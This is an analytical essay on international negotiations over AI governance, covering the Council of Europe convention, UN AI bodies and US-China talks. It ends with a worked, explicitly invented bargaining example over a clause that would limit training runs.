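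Governments drafted the text in a closed group. When campaign groups and human rights institutions asked to join in January 2023, Schneider refused, according to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*. Swissinfo reported that governments thought he had the right skills, while civil society representatives were unhappy with how the talks were going. He could do without the campaigners' trust because only governments could accept or reject the text.

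The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. At a meeting in January 2024, the United States led an effort to limit the treaty to public bodies, and it and several allies threatened not to sign if companies were included, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The European Commission insisted on including them. The committee reached a compromise in March, the deadline it had set itself.

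Under the final text, the convention's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other measures. Global Partners Digital (2024) had campaigned for treating the public and private sectors equally. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention didn't.

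Unlike constructive ambiguity, this device requires each state to announce which reading it has chosen, so other parties can at least see the gap. But the companies that build frontier AI fall within that gap. The convention also exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems, and developers train systems before releasing them.

The United States had influence because the members wanted its signature, since so many of the leading AI companies are American. The consensus rule doesn't explain that influence, because the United States was an observer with no vote, and the members could have adopted a stronger text without its support. It signed the “treaty” on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. In talks on frontier AI, a state with many of the developers could exert the same pressure under any voting rule.

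### The UN panel and dialogue

In November 2024 the president of the UN General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead negotiations on two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UN calls them co-facilitators, but they did the work of a chair. They circulated an outline in February 2025 and a full draft in March, then revised the draft repeatedly (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*).

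The revisions narrowed the project. An early June draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing an older UN agreement. By 17 July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited the panel and the dialogue to that domain. Another June draft (United Nations, 2025) called for consultations on a separate resolution about AI governance, but the adopted version calls only for common understandings on priorities.

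The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). That agreement did not last long, and the Assembly had to vote when it appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with the United States voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

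The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its co-chairs was Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber mechanism. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group that put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Limits on training would therefore compete with a goal that many governments rank higher. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

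The June draft also had the co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. No state has to accept a summary, which makes it much easier to produce than a chair's text but also means it commits nobody. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, told a Geneva audience that getting agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

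A separate series of AI summits has produced only voluntary declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a broader declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the United States and China further apart this year.

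### The United States and China

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the two governments could do more together than almost any larger group. They held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The latest talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on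 AI* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to it. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Each government could therefore keep its own name for the subject, a harmless use of ambiguity.

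The two governments also left open what counts as an incident, which is a more serious omission. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, named an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would have to report a break-in that did little damage under the first definition but not under the second.

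By November the governments were also in a new dispute about chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

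Bessent also said the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gave two versions of this in the same interview: people would be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, or they would be involved before either side launched a "major military operation". A drone strike on a single vehicle falls under the first version but probably not the second. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons.

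No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it weaker than even a bracketed draft, which at least shows each side what the other has not accepted. It is also vaguer than the 2024 understanding, which named one kind of decision. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

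### Would a go-between help?

The United States and China have made these arrangements directly, so it isn't obvious that they need an intermediary. They are only one pair of governments, while a CCW meeting has thousands of pairs. They also don't need the separate rooms that Pakistan and the Afghan government used to avoid recognising each other.

Proximity talks could still protect each side when it offers concessions. Suppose China would accept inspections of its largest data centres if the United States relaxed some chip controls. Offering this openly would reveal how much China wants the chips, and the United States might demand more in return. If the United States openly offered to slow training, China might infer that American companies had found something alarming. An intermediary who disclosed offers only when they matched would reduce both risks.

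An intermediary could also help with a third party that cannot easily join the talks. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not negotiate with its government as a state. The intermediary could ask Taiwanese manufacturers what they could record about chip sales, and Taiwan would not have to take part in the talks.

But it is hard to say who both powers would trust. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), whereas Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A UN official would therefore start at a disadvantage in Washington. Singapore is a more plausible choice, since it has close relations with both powers and supplied the chairs of the Law of the Sea and cyber talks. But officials in Beijing may distrust it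 because it works closely with the American military, and those in Washington may worry about its trade with China.

Two mediators, one trusted by each side, might do better than one whom neither trusts fully. The governments could also write a joint draft without a mediator, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chair could then take the draft to other countries. Those countries would have little say in it, but the main powers would have agreed first, which the test ban negotiators found was necessary.

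None of this would help if one side preferred to race. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he means it, he keeps a chance of winning without an agreement, and a limit on training has to be worth more to him than that chance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

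### Three problems that older talks had less of

Private companies know many of the facts that negotiators would need. A ministry may not know how many large training runs its companies plan, what each one costs, or whether engineers could split it into smaller ones. Triolo told VOA that before the two governments could report serious incidents to each other, both would need domestic rules requiring companies to disclose them. Governments would need similar rules to share information about training runs. The chemical weapons negotiators also depended on industry, but they had spent years studying ordinary chemical plants, and chemical reactors change more slowly than AI training methods.

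Companies also have an interest in what an agreement limits and how it is inspected. A leading developer might support a limit that its rivals would reach first, or exaggerate what inspectors could steal. An intermediary would therefore need technical staff who could question engineers and compare their answers.

Technical thresholds also go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A treaty that took three years to enter into force could therefore miss systems its drafters meant to cover.

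The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this problem by letting its parties tighten limits on chemicals without amending the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise put its threshold in an annex and require a yearly review. But the two main powers would probably each want a veto over changes, and either could then keep an outdated number in place. A new number also wouldn't help much if developers got more of a system's ability from work after the main training run, which a badly drafted threshold might not count.

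Finally, vague wording does more harm when one side has to check what the other is doing. The parties to a climate agreement can argue for years over which subsidies are "inefficient" and still publish comparable figures for emissions. By contrast, an inspector who has to find "significant" training runs cannot decide which buildings to visit. If a state reports nothing, its rival can't tell whether it trained nothing or decided its runs were not significant.

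### What the treaty proposals leave out

Several researchers have published proposals for an AI treaty. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the most advanced AI development. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones, track AI chips, and prohibit some research. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

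Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten take a less restrictive approach in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could train systems above a threshold, but only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would arrange audits and could pause a project if the risk was too high. Before making this proposal, they reviewed others published since 2023, comparing them on thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five processes: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and providing incentives.

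Bargaining is not one of the five. Both works concentrate on what states should agree to and how they could check it, and give much less attention to who would write the first draft or how a state could test a concession without committing itself. That focus is reasonable, because negotiators need to know what a workable treaty contains before they can bargain over it, but the order of bargaining also affects what the treaty contains. If the opening draft has a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, delegates may spend much of the talks raising it, and could then trade away inspections to get agreement on any number at all.

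### An invented clause

The following clause is invented. It resembles what a chair might have in front of her a few days before a conference ends.

> States [shall] [should] notify training runs above [10²⁶] [10²⁷] operations, checked by [inspection] [self-declaration].

The brackets allow eight versions. The lower threshold, 10²⁶ operations, has a precedent in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a developer might get 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations and nearly ten months to reach the higher threshold, 10²⁷. The larger run is therefore much harder to hide, though newer chips shorten both times.

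Suppose two states matter, P and Q. P thinks Q would hide its training runs, so it wants inspections. Q fears that inspectors would steal technical secrets, and the fear grows with the number of sites they visit. Q expects 20 runs a year above the lower threshold and four above the higher one. The table gives each state's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| Version | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
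| Shall, 10²⁶, inspection | 12 | −8 |
| Shall, 10²⁶, self-declaration | −4 | 3 |
| Shall, 10²⁷, inspection | 7 | 3 |
| Shall, 10²⁷, self-declaration | −1 | 4 |
| Should, with any threshold and any check | 1 | 1 |

P loses from self-declaration because it would report its own runs honestly but couldn't trust Q's reports. Both states gain a point from any "should" version because they can take credit for an agreement without having to do anything.

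Only one of the four binding versions leaves both states better off. P accepts the higher threshold and Q accepts inspection. A chair might write it like this:

> Each party shall notify the secretariat at least 30 days before a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations begins on its territory or under the control of a company based there. Inspectors may visit the site and compare its computing records with the notification. The parties shall review the threshold every year.

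The reference to companies matters because a developer can rent chips in another country. The review gives P some protection against an outdated threshold. A real text would also have to define an operation and explain how to count a run split among several sites.

Neither state has much reason to make its concession first. If P accepted 10²⁷ and Q then refused inspection, the resulting text would be worth −1 to P. If Q accepted inspection and P kept 10²⁶, the text would be worth −8 to Q. Delegates who settle the brackets one at a time could therefore fail to agree even though a good package exists.

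Now suppose they are still stuck at three in the morning on the last day. Someone produces this:

> States should, as appropriate, share timely information on significant training activities, taking into account relevant technical thresholds and using suitable means of verification, including national declarations.

Every state could sign it. P can point to "verification" and Q to "national declarations". None of them could break it.

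| Wording | What a state could do |
|---|---|
| "should, as appropriate" | Report nothing and call that appropriate |
| "timely" | Report after it has released the system |
| "significant training activities" | Decide that its own runs are not significant |
| "relevant technical thresholds" | Choose its own number |
| "suitable means of verification, including national declarations" | Check itself |

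This version can do harm before anyone signs it. If Q expects it to be available on the last night, Q's alternative to the package is worth 1 instead of 0. Q would still choose the package, which is worth 3 to it. But if inspections were slightly more burdensome and the package were worth only 0.5 to Q, Q would hold out for the weak text, even though it would have accepted the package if the only alternative were failure. A chair with such a fallback should keep it secret, and she may have to convince delegates that she would rather report failure than use it.

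### What the chair would have to find out

The chair can find the package only if she learns that Q objects mainly to the number of inspections. In public, Q would probably say that it rejects foreign inspectors on principle, since admitting that four sites might be tolerable would invite P to ask for 20. The chair could ask Q in private, "Would you accept inspections if they covered only runs above 10²⁷ and inspectors saw computing records but not the model itself?" If Q still says no, she should ask whether any number of visits would be acceptable. If the answer is none, the dispute is about principle and a higher threshold won't settle it.

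The chair needs to find out what P fears from systems between the two thresholds. P may want the lower threshold because it expects systems in that range to be dangerous, or it may have chosen a low number to leave room for bargaining. She can ask whether P would accept 10²⁷ if Q accepted inspections and a yearly review.

She could also give each state a list of the eight versions and ask it to mark the ones it could accept. With the values in the table, P would mark both binding versions with inspection, Q would mark three binding versions, and the package would be the only binding version on both lists. Both would also mark all four "should" versions, so she should ask about the binding ones first. Q might lie and leave out the package, hoping to get binding self-declaration instead. But P would rather have no agreement than that, so Q would lose the only binding deal available.

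She would have to put some of her questions to companies, including how many runs they expected above each threshold, how easily they could split a run, and which records would prove a run's size without exposing how they designed the system. If Q's companies expected 15 runs above 10²⁷ instead of four, the higher threshold would give Q much less protection and the package might fail. She would have to ask again before the final draft, because plans from six months earlier could be out of date.

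Bargaining between the United States and China would be harder than in the example. Both probably fear inspections, the United States because its companies could lose their lead and China because inspections could expose military work. If inspections were a loss to both, raising the threshold would only reduce that loss. A chair would then have to bring in another issue. Chips are the obvious one, but the United States has so far kept them out of the talks.

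### Precedent and conjecture

Older negotiations support parts of this approach. Rival powers have drafted a treaty together before, and governments have accepted intrusive inspections by consensus. In the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a late compromise kept the United States in but made duties on companies largely optional. The weak clause also resembles existing texts, including the CCW's new mandate.

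Limits on training have no comparable precedent. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm the size of a training run from records kept by chips or data centres, but no treaty has used them, and nobody knows whether they would work against a government determined to cheat. The idea that a higher threshold would make inspections acceptable is also a guess, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has said so. Finding an intermediary whom both would trust may be even harder.

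The incident channel would be an easier place to test some of these guesses. The two governments have already agreed to create it, and to do so they must settle smaller versions of the same questions: what to report, how serious it has to be, and how much each side must reveal. If they can't agree on a written definition of an incident, they are unlikely to agree on one for a training run.
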